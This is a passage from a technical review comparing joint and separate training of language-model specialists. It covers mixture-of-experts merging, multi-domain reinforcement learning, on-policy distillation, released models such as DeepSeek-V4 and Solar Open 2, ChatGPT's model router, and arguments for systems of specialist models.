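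In a shorter run, freezing the experts during the joint stage made almost no difference to the average score. Their separate training had apparently been sufficient, and the joint stage mainly trained the router and repaired the averaged attention layers. The router often sent school mathematics problems to the code expert and the original Llama expert, so its choices did not always match the experts' labels.

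Branch-Train-MiX still requires one developer to hold all the data for the last stage. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement, so organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their documents. Everyone starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner builds a small MoE with two experts, one a frozen copy of the public feed-forward networks and the other a trainable copy. The attention layers are also frozen. The new expert therefore learns to work alongside the public one, and because every owner's expert is trained this way, the experts can work together without having been trained together.

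Each owner also trains one row of the router's weight matrix, which scores how well a token suits that owner's expert. A developer assembles the full model by collecting the experts and stacking the rows. The developer can then tune the router on public text that resembles the private data. The table gives average scores for a version with public text, mathematics, code and educational text.

| System | Average score |
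|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Plain average of the specialists' weights | 39.6 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Ensemble of specialists | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Joint MoE, equal compute and half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint MoE, twice the compute and all the data | 51.5 |

Training a joint MoE takes about twice as much compute per token as training FlexOlmo's experts, so at equal compute the joint model trains on only half the data. FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher overall in that comparison, but the joint model scored 3.7 points higher when trained on all the data. The joint model was better at programming in both cases, scoring 22.2 against FlexOlmo's 17.3 at equal compute.

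How the experts are trained matters more than combining them in an MoE. When Shi and colleagues trained the specialists without the frozen public expert, the average score fell to 38.8 because the specialists diverged too much. Branch-Train-MiX scored only 40.0 when they limited its final stage to public data, so it seems to depend heavily on joint training at the end.

A larger version combines public text with seven other collections and has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. It scored 52.4 on a wider set of tests, against 47.6 for the best ensemble. An operator can leave out a data owner's expert without retraining the model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. A jointly trained MoE may score higher, but it has no comparable way to withdraw one owner's data.

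### Results at larger scale

Only the merging law covers base models as large as 72 billion parameters. Its specialists were trained on worked solutions, so it may not apply to specialists trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison of merging, ensembling and routing used a single base model of 2.8 billion parameters. The gated specialists had at most 4.9 billion parameters in total, and Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo both started from models of about 7 billion.

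Larger models could favor either approach. Interference shrinks as networks grow, which should help joint training. But larger training runs use more processors, so avoiding communication between specialists should save more. A lead of 0.6 or 1.5 points at 7 billion parameters is too small to show which effect would be larger.

Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo also started from generalist models that had already received most of the training. Branch-Train-MiX used Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens before the specialists and the joint stage added about 0.5 trillion. FlexOlmo's public model had trained on 1 trillion tokens before each owner added 50 billion. These experiments support dividing the later stages of training among specialists, but they don't show that specialists could replace the monolithic model they start from.

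## Reinforcement learning on many domains together or apart

Developers can divide reinforcement learning among specialists, as Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo did with later stages of ordinary training. In the most detailed comparison so far, one run on five mixed domains matched five separately trained specialists using little more than half the compute. Mixed training did worse in three other experiments, all of which included chat or creative writing. Both approaches produce a single network, so these experiments are mainly about how to train a monolithic model and are only indirect evidence on whether to release a modular one.

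### The two recipes

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

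In the mixed recipe, each batch contains prompts from every domain, and each domain has its own scoring rule. A program can compare a math answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Chat responses can't be checked this way, so a model trained on human preferences scores them.

To train on domains separately, the developer makes several copies of one starting model, trains each copy on one domain, and then combines the trained copies into one network. Merging their weights, for example with task arithmetic or TIES, takes the least compute. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation takes more because it requires further training.

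### How on-policy distillation works

The student usually starts as a copy of the model from which the specialists branched. It generates a complete answer to a prompt from one domain. The specialist for that domain acts as the teacher and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new answers.

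The difference between the two sets of probabilities at one position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the teacher's. For example, with three possible tokens, the student might give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.3 × ln(3/7) + 0, or about 0.40. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Because the sum is weighted by the student's probabilities, the penalty is largest for tokens to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one.

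Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, write the objective for several teachers as

*J* = Σ *α*ᵢ E[Σₜ KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ᵢ,ₜ)]

where *α*ᵢ is the share of domain *i*, *t* runs over the positions in an answer, and E is the average over prompts from that domain and the student's answers to them.

This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one score per answer. The student also learns what to do after its own mistakes, which it would not see if it only copied finished answers from the teacher. However, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that the teacher therefore remains the target even where a different answer would earn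 a higher reward.

### Five domains on one small model

Companies use both methods but publish little about how they compare. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested them on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 14 million examples covering mathematics, programming, science, chat and tool use. From the fine-tuned model, they trained five specialists for 400 steps each, one each for mathematics, programming, science, following instructions and using tools. They also trained one mixed model from it on all five domains for 1,000 steps. Every domain used rewards that a program could check.

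The table averages the scores on nine benchmarks by domain. The specialist column gives each specialist's score in its own domain.

| | Starting model | Specialist | Specialists distilled into one model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | 54.0 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 59.9 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 30.4 |
| Following instructions | 59.0 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
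| Using tools | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

The distilled and mixed models are too close to rank. Both did better on average than the specialists did in their own domains, so even a router that always picked the right specialist would have scored lower, and it would have required storing five models. The specialist stayed ahead only in programming.

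The two approaches differed more in compute than in scores. Training the five specialists took 15,779 GPU-hours and distilling them took another 1,452, while the mixed run took 10,051, or 58.3% of that total. The mixed run used more GPU-hours per step than the specialists did on average, so it saved compute entirely by needing half as many steps. When the researchers merged specialists trained for only 200 steps each, to match the mixed run's 1,000 steps in total, the merged model averaged 57.03 and the mixed model 61.18.

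If a developer already has the specialists and only the science one needs retraining, that takes 1,141 GPU-hours. Repeating the distillation brings the total to about 2,600, roughly a quarter of the GPU-hours needed for a new mixed run. However, a developer with a mixed model could also try a short extra run on science alone.

Without any further training, two methods of merging the specialists' weights did almost as well as distillation. TIES averaged 61.00 and task arithmetic 60.22, compared with 61.57 for distillation. Plain averaging of the weights, which dilutes each specialist's changes, reached only 53.74.

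The researchers found transfer between most of the domains. Training on mathematics alone raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 58.5, while training on science raised it to only 53.8. No other single domain improved tool use, but merging the tool-use and programming specialists raised the tool-use score from 59.1 to 62.3. Some interference remained on individual problems. On one problem from AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, the mixed model was right 58% of the time, compared with 81% for the mathematics specialist. The mixed model did better on another problem, where it was right 55% of the time and the specialist 5%.

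The mixed model also did much worse than the others on a test outside these benchmarks. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether the reasoning was sufficient to support a correct one. The starting model scored 83.3, the merged model 82.3, the distilled model 81.0 and the mixed model 58.1. The test used only one wording of the question, so the mixed model may have become worse at checking reasoning or may only have responded badly to that wording.

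### Experiments in which mixing does harm

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found a clearer conflict between mathematics and chat. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each domain alone and on an equal mixture of the two. The mathematics specialist averaged 61.3 on mathematics and the chat specialist averaged 47.9 on chat, while the mixed model scored 58.9 on mathematics and 38.0 on chat. A model made by averaging the two specialists' weights scored only 6.9 on chat.

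The mixed model's chat average was lower than the specialist's almost entirely because of AlpacaEval 2, one of the three chat benchmarks, where it scored 26.2 and the specialist scored 57.2. It did slightly better than the specialist on WildBench and nearly as well on creative writing. The average therefore suggests a broader loss of chat ability than the individual scores do.

Cai and colleagues attribute the interference to gradients that point in opposing directions. Their remedy builds on gradient surgery, an existing method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If the gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ have a negative dot product, the method replaces *g*₁ with

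*g*₁ − (*g*₁·*g*₂ / |*g*₂|²) *g*₂

and changes *g*₂ in the same way. Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each module of the network, such as an attention or feed-forward block, so a conflict in one module doesn't alter updates elsewhere. With this change, the mixed Qwen model scored 60.0 on mathematics and 50.6 on chat, which is higher than the chat specialist.

Opposing gradients don't explain every case of interference between domains. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. Training on all four together gave a mathematics score of 64.8, close to the mathematics specialist's 66.8. When they trained on the domains one after another, the score reached 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after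 creative writing. Yet the gradients for mathematics and question answering, measured across the whole network during joint training, were almost unrelated.

They explain the damage by how sensitive mathematics is to particular changes. If later training changes the weights by *δ*, the mathematics loss changes by

Δ*L* = *g*·*δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

where *g* is the gradient of the mathematics loss before the change and *H* is its average curvature along the way. At the end of mathematics training, *g* should be close to zero, so curvature can determine most of the damage. A change of 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 1 raises the loss by 0.005, while the same change in a direction with a curvature of 100 raises it by 0.5. A small update can therefore do a lot of harm in a few sensitive directions.

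To test this, Ding and colleagues looked for parts of the network that both domains used and that training on question answering had changed in a conflicting direction. Undoing the changes to a selected 9.8% of units recovered 57% of the lost mathematics accuracy and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. A short extra run on mathematics at the end of the sequence worked better, raising the mathematics score to 66.0 and giving a four-domain average of 66.4, compared with 65.6 for joint training. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

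Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *One Step, One Lead* that joint training of Qwen3-4B did clearly worse than separate training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in programming. They trace part of the problem to consecutive updates that undo each other. In a controlled test, the correlation with later damage was 0.40 for this reversal and −0.19 for gradient similarity. Their method gives one domain more weight at each step and discourages reversing the previous step's changes.

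They also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total parameters. Ordinary mixed training raised its average over the four domains only from 42.8 to 43.0 and lowered its programming score from 33.1 to 26.0. Their method raised the average to 48.2 and the programming score to 45.3. The comparison at this size includes no specialists, so it can't show whether separate training would have done better. Gradient surgery also helped this model, but on an 8-billion-parameter dense model it did worse than ordinary mixed training, averaging 32.7 against 35.1.

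### Why the results differ

The next table compares the average score of specialists, each tested in its own domain, with that of one mixed model. The last two rows use the same mathematics and chat benchmarks, but the mixed model in the last row also trained on instruction following.

| Experiment | Training domains | Specialists | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Mathematics, programming, science, instructions, tools | 60.2 | 61.2 |
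| Ding and colleagues | Mathematics, programming, questions, creative writing | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen | Mathematics, chat | 54.6 | 48.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen | Mathematics, chat, instructions | 54.6 | 54.3 |

Model size can't explain the disagreement, because mixing was harmless in one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and harmful in two others. Mixing gave the 30-billion-parameter model little benefit. Interference may still fade in much larger networks, as it does in pretraining.

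The type of reward is a more plausible explanation. All the rewards in *To Mix or To Merge* came from fixed rules, while the other three experiments also used a model to grade chat or creative writing. Cai and colleagues found that mathematics training usually makes a model's choice of words more predictable and chat training makes it more varied, so the two domains favour different behaviour. But in Ding and colleagues' experiment, creative writing didn't get worse with joint training. Programming declined the most, and question answering hurt mathematics more than creative writing did.

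The choice of domains matters too. On Qwen, adding instruction following to the mixture nearly closed the gap with the specialists, and gradient surgery then added only 0.4 points to the overall average. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient surgery still added 5.3 points, so the effect of a mixture also depends on the model.

The model's training before reinforcement learning may matter as much as any of these factors. *To Mix or To Merge* used a model already trained on millions of examples across all five kinds of task, and acknowledges that this could have increased transfer. Cai and colleagues started with base models without this training. Mixing did the most measured harm when a base model was trained with a preference-based reward, but no experiment has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

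### What consolidation loses

Distillation can reproduce a specialist's scores without reproducing all of its abilities. Wang and colleagues first showed this with a small model on arithmetic problems of graded length. The teacher trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and on problems of that length its student gained 93 to 96% as much as the teacher had. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, the student gained only 76 to 86% as much.

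They then trained Qwen3-8B specialists on three sets of mathematics problems and distilled them. Students distilled from a single teacher reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks. On harder competition problems, these students scored 8.6 points below the starting model, and their teachers scored 11.4 points below it. A student distilled from several teachers scored 11.2 points below the starting model, while a model trained with mixed reinforcement learning scored 15.7 points below it. The researchers had classed a benchmark as outside the training range if any teacher scored less than about 97% of the starting model's result. This definition guarantees some loss by the teachers, but it doesn't account for the advantage of distillation over mixed training.

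The breadth of the prompts mattered as well as the quality of the teacher. When the student trained on only narrow data with the much larger Qwen3-32B as its teacher, it still ended 3.0 points below its starting level. Replacing a tenth of one data set with more varied mathematics problems removed the loss on every benchmark tested.

A more serious limit for a system with many tasks is that skills learned separately may not work together. Wang and colleagues distilled a programming teacher and a long-document teacher into one student, which improved at both skills. But on questions about long programs, which need both, its score stayed at 44. The teachers scored 50 and 58, and mixed reinforcement learning reached 46. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, a student trained on programming and tool use improved from 6.6 to 8.1, compared with 7.8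 for mixed training and 9.8 for the teacher.

Distillation beat mixed training by about one point on average over three such combinations, so neither was clearly better at combining skills. Mixed training did better in a toy arithmetic task in which a small network learned two operations separately and then had to chain them. The distilled students stopped improving at 80 to 90% accuracy, and the mixed run later surpassed them, possibly because it kept receiving correct scores while the students could only imitate imperfect teachers.

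Consolidation is also harder when specialists have moved far from their common starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six specialists built from a model with 35 billion total parameters, each trained with extensive fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 70.1, and the specialists averaged 73.7 in their own domains. The best merging method recovered 42% of that gain, and plain multi-teacher distillation recovered 30%.

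One cause was an imbalance between the teachers. If training averages the loss over all tokens, domains with long answers have more influence. In this experiment, answers averaged 5,500 tokens for general reasoning and 1,100 for perception (questions about images and videos). With equal numbers of prompts, reasoning would supply 30% of the tokens and perception 6%, compared with an equal share of 17%. An existing method that rebalances the teachers' influence raised recovery from 30% to 69%.

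Liang and colleagues give every teacher equal weight. The student starts from the average of the original model and all six specialists, which brings its predictions closer to theirs. It trains mainly on prompts that a specialist answered correctly and the original model did not. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as an extra teacher to limit forgetting, and a final stage of ten updates targets the skills that still lag. Together these changes recovered 97% of the gain, raising the score from 71.2 with plain distillation to 73.6.

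### Students that outperform their teachers

Liang and colleagues' consolidated model scored 62.9 on perception, compared with 61.6 for the perception specialist. Park and colleagues obtained a larger improvement by no longer using the teacher as the target. They trained four 4-billion-parameter specialists on logic puzzles and similar tasks, and used them to teach one 8-billion-parameter student.

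Their method starts from the student's own reinforcement-learning gradient, *g*. It compares each teacher's predictions before and after that teacher's training to find the direction, *d*, in which the training moved them. It then strengthens the part of the student's gradient that lies along that direction:

*g*′ = *g* + *λ*(*d*·*g*)*d*

With *d* of length 1 and *λ* set to 0.5, that part grows by 50% and the rest stays the same. If moving away from the teacher increases the student's reward, the dot product is negative and the method strengthens that movement. The teacher therefore affects how fast the student learns certain things, but the rewards still determine what counts as an improvement.

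The teachers averaged 44.7 on their own tasks. Averaged over five points during training, the student scored 43.1 with ordinary distillation, 47.7 with mixed reinforcement learning and 58.8 with the new method, which beat the teachers on all four tasks. The student was twice the size of its teachers, which gave it more room to surpass them. The comparison between methods is fairer, because all the students started from the same model and wrote the same number of answers per update. However, it doesn't count the compute used to train the four teachers, which mixed training avoids. Park and colleagues also note that the method doesn't help when every answer in a group earns the same reward, since *g* is then zero.

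Consolidation may not need further training at all. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, each with 7 billion parameters. They had each specialist answer 256 problems and recorded the inputs that reached every layer as it read its own answers. For each layer, they then calculated the single set of weights *W* that comes closest to reproducing both specialists' outputs, by minimising

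Σ E|*Wx* − *W*ᵢ*x*|²

where *W*ᵢ is specialist *i*'s weights and *x* is an input that this specialist's layer received. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the whole procedure took a few GPU-hours per specialist. The choice of answers mattered a great deal, because a few mathematics answers had fallen into endless repetition and supplied a large share of the tokens. With those included, the combined model did no better on AIME 2025 than one made by task arithmetic.

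The combined model averaged 61.1 on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the programming specialist. It did better mainly because each specialist was weak in the other's domain. A router that always chose the right specialist would have averaged 62.8 but would have needed both models in memory.

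## How released models are built, and the case for systems of specialists

Companies that release large models also choose between joint and separate training, with far larger budgets than the experimenters had. The developers of several recent open models combine the two by training specialists separately and then distilling them into one network for release. These choices are only observational evidence, because each developer changed many things at once.

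### Separate training, single release

*DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) describes two mixture-of-experts (MoE) models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, while Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active. DeepSeek pretrained Pro on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly 30,000 times as many as the largest runs Tian and colleagues used to fit their scaling law. Testing a second design at that scale would take about as many operations again, which is why developers' choices are worth studying.

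After pretraining, DeepSeek trained a separate model for each of several domains, including mathematics, programming, agent tasks and following instructions. It fine-tuned each model on data from its domain, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards designed for that domain. It then used on-policy distillation to train a single student model, with more than ten of these specialists as teachers. DeepSeek says this avoids the performance loss that often follows weight merging or mixed reinforcement learning, but its description of the method includes no measurements of the difference. The small experiments give conflicting results on whether mixed training hurts performance, and DeepSeek's choice is some evidence that it does in very large models.

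The Korean company Upstage followed a similar plan for a model with 250 billion total parameters and 15 billion active ones, which it describes in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Upstage did not separate the domains from the start. It first fine-tuned one model on everything and ran mixed reinforcement learning, mainly on science and mathematics. Only then did it train twelve specialists:

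- three for reasoning (mathematics, science and code)
- five for agent work (programming, general tool use, search, and office tasks in one or several workspaces)
- four for behaviour (following instructions, human preferences, safety, and declining to answer when unsure)

Upstage calls a specialist of this kind "neither balanced nor deployable alone". Combining the specialists also saves memory. Twelve 250-billion-parameter models have 3 trillion parameters in total and need 6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the finished student needs half a terabyte. Even during distillation, Upstage kept only one teacher on its graphics processors at a time and swapped the others in from ordinary memory.

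Upstage trained the student only to match its teachers, with no reward for correct answers, and accepted that the student would have little chance of surpassing them. With this method, the student had to generate only one answer per prompt instead of a group, so each training step could cover more prompts.

Xiaomi and NVIDIA had already used multi-teacher distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, also lists Qwen3 and GLM-5 among the technique's public users. However, developers also use it for other purposes, such as passing a large model's skills to a smaller one or stopping a late training stage from undoing an earlier one. Zhang treats company reports as evidence that developers use a method, and keeps them separate from research that tests how well it works.

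### Helper models and reusable parts

DeepSeek also removed some separate models that chatbots usually rely on, such as a small helper that decides whether a message needs a web search or writes a title for the conversation. The helper can't use the main model's cache, so it has to read the whole conversation itself. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the main model does these jobs when it receives a special token, which shortens the user's wait and saves engineers from maintaining a second model. Leaving out attention, a helper with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to read a conversation of 100,000 tokens. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro has already read the conversation and needs ten more tokens to make the same decision, it uses about 10¹², or 200 times fewer.

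For reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek also replaced the usual separate reward model with the network being trained. The network grades its own answers, and training improves both its writing and its grading. This makes the grading less independent, but DeepSeek reports that the arrangement needs few human annotations.

Upstage's experience suggests that the experts inside an MoE are hard to reuse. It started Solar Open 2 with some weights from Solar Open 1, mostly shared ones, including attention, the token vocabulary and the expert that runs on every token. These reused weights made up 2.3% of the new model. Upstage started the other experts, with about 242 billion parameters, from random values because the 128 old experts had no natural match among the 320 new ones. In a test on a slightly smaller model, the reused weights cut the tokens needed to reach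 a given loss early in training from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion. Upstage didn't measure the effect of reusing the old experts, so they may have had some value.

### Sizes of open models

The table gives the sizes of several open models that Upstage and DeepSeek describe or compare.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
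| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 310 billion | 15 billion | 5% |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6% |
| Command A+ | 218 billion | 25 billion | 11% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 100% |

Most of these models are close to the 5% to 9% that Zhao and colleagues recommended from their scaling law. Mistral Medium 3.5 is the only dense one. In Upstage's own tests, Solar Open 2 scored higher than Mistral's model on 15 of 16 English benchmarks. It used about an eighth of the computation per token but had twice as many parameters to store. The two models also differ in data and training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of using experts.

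DeepSeek's two models show a pattern also seen in the scaling experiments. Flash did worse than Pro on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to Flash's smaller size, but came close on reasoning when it could write longer chains of thought. It still trailed Pro on the most complex agent tasks.

### What became of the GPT-5 router

OpenAI tried a more visibly modular design when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, with a router in ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router's choice depended on the type and complexity of a request, whether it needed tools, and explicit hints such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour and switched people to smaller models once they reached their usage limits. It therefore sorted requests mainly by difficulty, rather than sending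 them to specialists in law, medicine or programming.

Many users disliked it. Fortune (2025) quoted a company founder, Anand Chowdhary: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users. It also let people choose the mode themselves, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most to stay with the automatic setting (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

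In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second use for routing, in which the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, one message at a time. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that these switches were temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest plans to reasoning models. Gizmodo reported that these users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they asked for the slower model, and presented the change as a way to cut costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* linked it to users' dislike of waiting. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept automatic switching. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 notice in which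 they could choose Instant, Thinking or Pro, with automatic switching available as a setting.

The change in December is weak evidence against routing as a technique, because a router can pick the best model for every question and still annoy users who want a quick reply, or cost too much on a free plan. The episode does show that the company that runs a router has its own interests. On a flat subscription, a stronger model costs the company more but costs the user nothing extra, so the two may disagree about which requests should get it.

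Single models have since taken over part of the router's main job. DeepSeek-V4 has three levels of reasoning effort in one network, and DeepSeek trained each level with a different length limit. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described a similar range in ordinary chat, from Instant to Extra High. The model depended mainly on the user's plan. Most paid plans used GPT-6 Sol, while the free plan and Go, a cheaper paid plan, used GPT-6 Luna. Only the top setting, Pro, used the larger GPT-6 Astra.

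### The strongest closed models

OpenAI now offers several generalist models at different prices. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI also has a few narrower models, including separate ones for voice conversations and GPT-Rosalind, which it offers to approved life-science laboratories. GPT-Rosalind suggests that there is demand for specialists, but the approval process suggests that OpenAI also wants to control who can use it. GPT-6 Pro can run several agents in parallel on parts of one task, so a product can divide the work even if its models are generalists.

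These facts don't reveal how the networks are built. OpenAI kept the architecture of GPT-5's models and router secret. We can't tell from GPT-6.2's product descriptions whether Astra is dense or an MoE, how many parameters it has, or whether OpenAI trained specialists first and combined them. Prices don't help much either, because two companies can reach the same price with very different designs. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The same uncertainty applies to Google's Gemini 4. The names and prices of these three models show only that they are sold as general models.

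Separate training followed by release as a single model is therefore well documented only for open models, which were somewhat behind the best closed models. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed them by three to six months on reasoning.

### The case for societies of specialists

Some researchers think the field should release specialist models as well as train them. K. Eric Drexler made an early version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes "comprehensive AI services". Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, and some of which would develop new services. Together, these services could do everything people want from a general intelligence without any one of them needing to be a general agent.

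A single network can provide several services in this sense. OpenAI uses GPT-6 Astra for its always-on personal agents, its Pro reasoning option and some of the work in its programming tool, Codex. Products have multiplied, as Drexler expected, but many of them share one general model.

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue more directly for separate models. They propose that independent "judge" models rate thousands of existing models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias. Routers would then use these ratings and each user's preferences to choose a model for every request. A user with a legal question could see that the router had sent it to a legal specialist model with recent case law. Several of the authors work at Martian, which builds model routers.

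Quirke and colleagues also make an economic argument. A developer with an excellent model for one narrow field now struggles to find users, because people prefer a single product that does everything. If a router sat behind a common interface, the developer would only have to be best in that field. They hope this would weaken the largest AI companies, but acknowledge that a few firms could instead dominate the routers or the specialist models.

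Advocates of specialist systems also draw on older theories of specialisation, which fit AI models less well than they fit people. In David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at every task gains by specialising, because an hour spent on one task can't be spent on another. A company can run as many copies of a model as its hardware allows, so using a generalist for law doesn't prevent it from using the same model for medicine. Models should therefore be compared by how much compute each needs to do a given job.

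Condorcet's jury theorem, which Quirke and colleagues apply to judges, requires jurors to make independent errors. Three judges that are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Quirke and colleagues accept that many specialists will be adapted from the same few foundation models, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

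*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the specialists from scratch. Each would be a small language model, typically with 3 to 32 billion parameters, trained for one domain using explicit abstractions such as formal logic or a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for example from a drug to the enzyme it blocks and from that enzyme to a disease. A program can follow several links to create a question and the reasoning that answers it, then use the same links during reinforcement learning to check each step of the model's reasoning.

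A small general model would receive each request, split it up and send the parts to specialists. Belova and colleagues expect such a "society" to approach the breadth of a general intelligence as it gains members. Quirke and colleagues suggest that coordinated models could reach artificial general intelligence sooner than a single model, unless one model achieves it suddenly.

### Cost per token and per solved problem

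Using a frontier model to answer easy questions is needlessly expensive. Quirke and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, a cascade that tries one model at a time and stops when a judge accepts the answer. It matched the quality of a single model at a cost up to 2.4 times lower. Another router, CARROT, outscored every single model in its pool at a range of prices. These results support routing, but the pools consisted mostly of general models, so the savings came largely from using cheap generalists for easy requests.

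Whether a cheap model saves money also depends on how often it fails and what a failure costs. The next table uses OpenAI's prices for output tokens, which are $10 per million for GPT-6.2 Sol and $40 per million for Astra. The success rates are invented. We assume that every attempt takes 50,000 tokens and that Astra can solve every problem Sol can. In the cascade, Astra attempts only the problems that Sol failed.

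| | Sol only | Astra only | Sol, then Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model cost per problem | $0.50 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Problems solved | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Model cost per solved problem | $1.00 | $2.50 | $1.88 |
| Cost per solved problem with a $5 check of each attempt | $11.00 | $8.75 | $11.25 |

If checking is free, as when a program can run tests, the cascade saves a quarter of the cost of using Astra alone. If checking each answer takes $5 worth of a person's time, Astra alone is cheapest. Astra becomes cheaper than Sol once a check costs more than $2. Checking could also make a specialist with a low price per token more expensive overall than the generalist, unless the specialist fails less often.

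Newer general models also reduce how much a specialist can save. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price of most tokens had fallen by only 20%, so much of the saving probably came from the model using fewer tokens.

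Belova and colleagues also argue that running models now uses more energy than training them, and that activating only the relevant small specialists would cut this use by orders of magnitude. That would be true compared with an enormous dense model, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses only 13 billion parameters per token, slightly fewer than a dense specialist with 14 billion and less than half as many as one with 32 billion. By this measure, a sparse generalist already achieves most of the saving. The specialist has a clearer advantage in memory. At four bits per parameter, 14 billion parameters take 7 GB, while Flash's 284 billion take 142 GB.

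### Private data, local use and separate updates

A model that fits in 7 GB can run on a laptop, which matters to a clinic that isn't allowed to send patient records to another company. Belova and colleagues also point out that hospitals, law firms and manufacturers hold valuable documents that will never appear on the open web. If they train a small model on these documents, they keep control of both the documents and the model.

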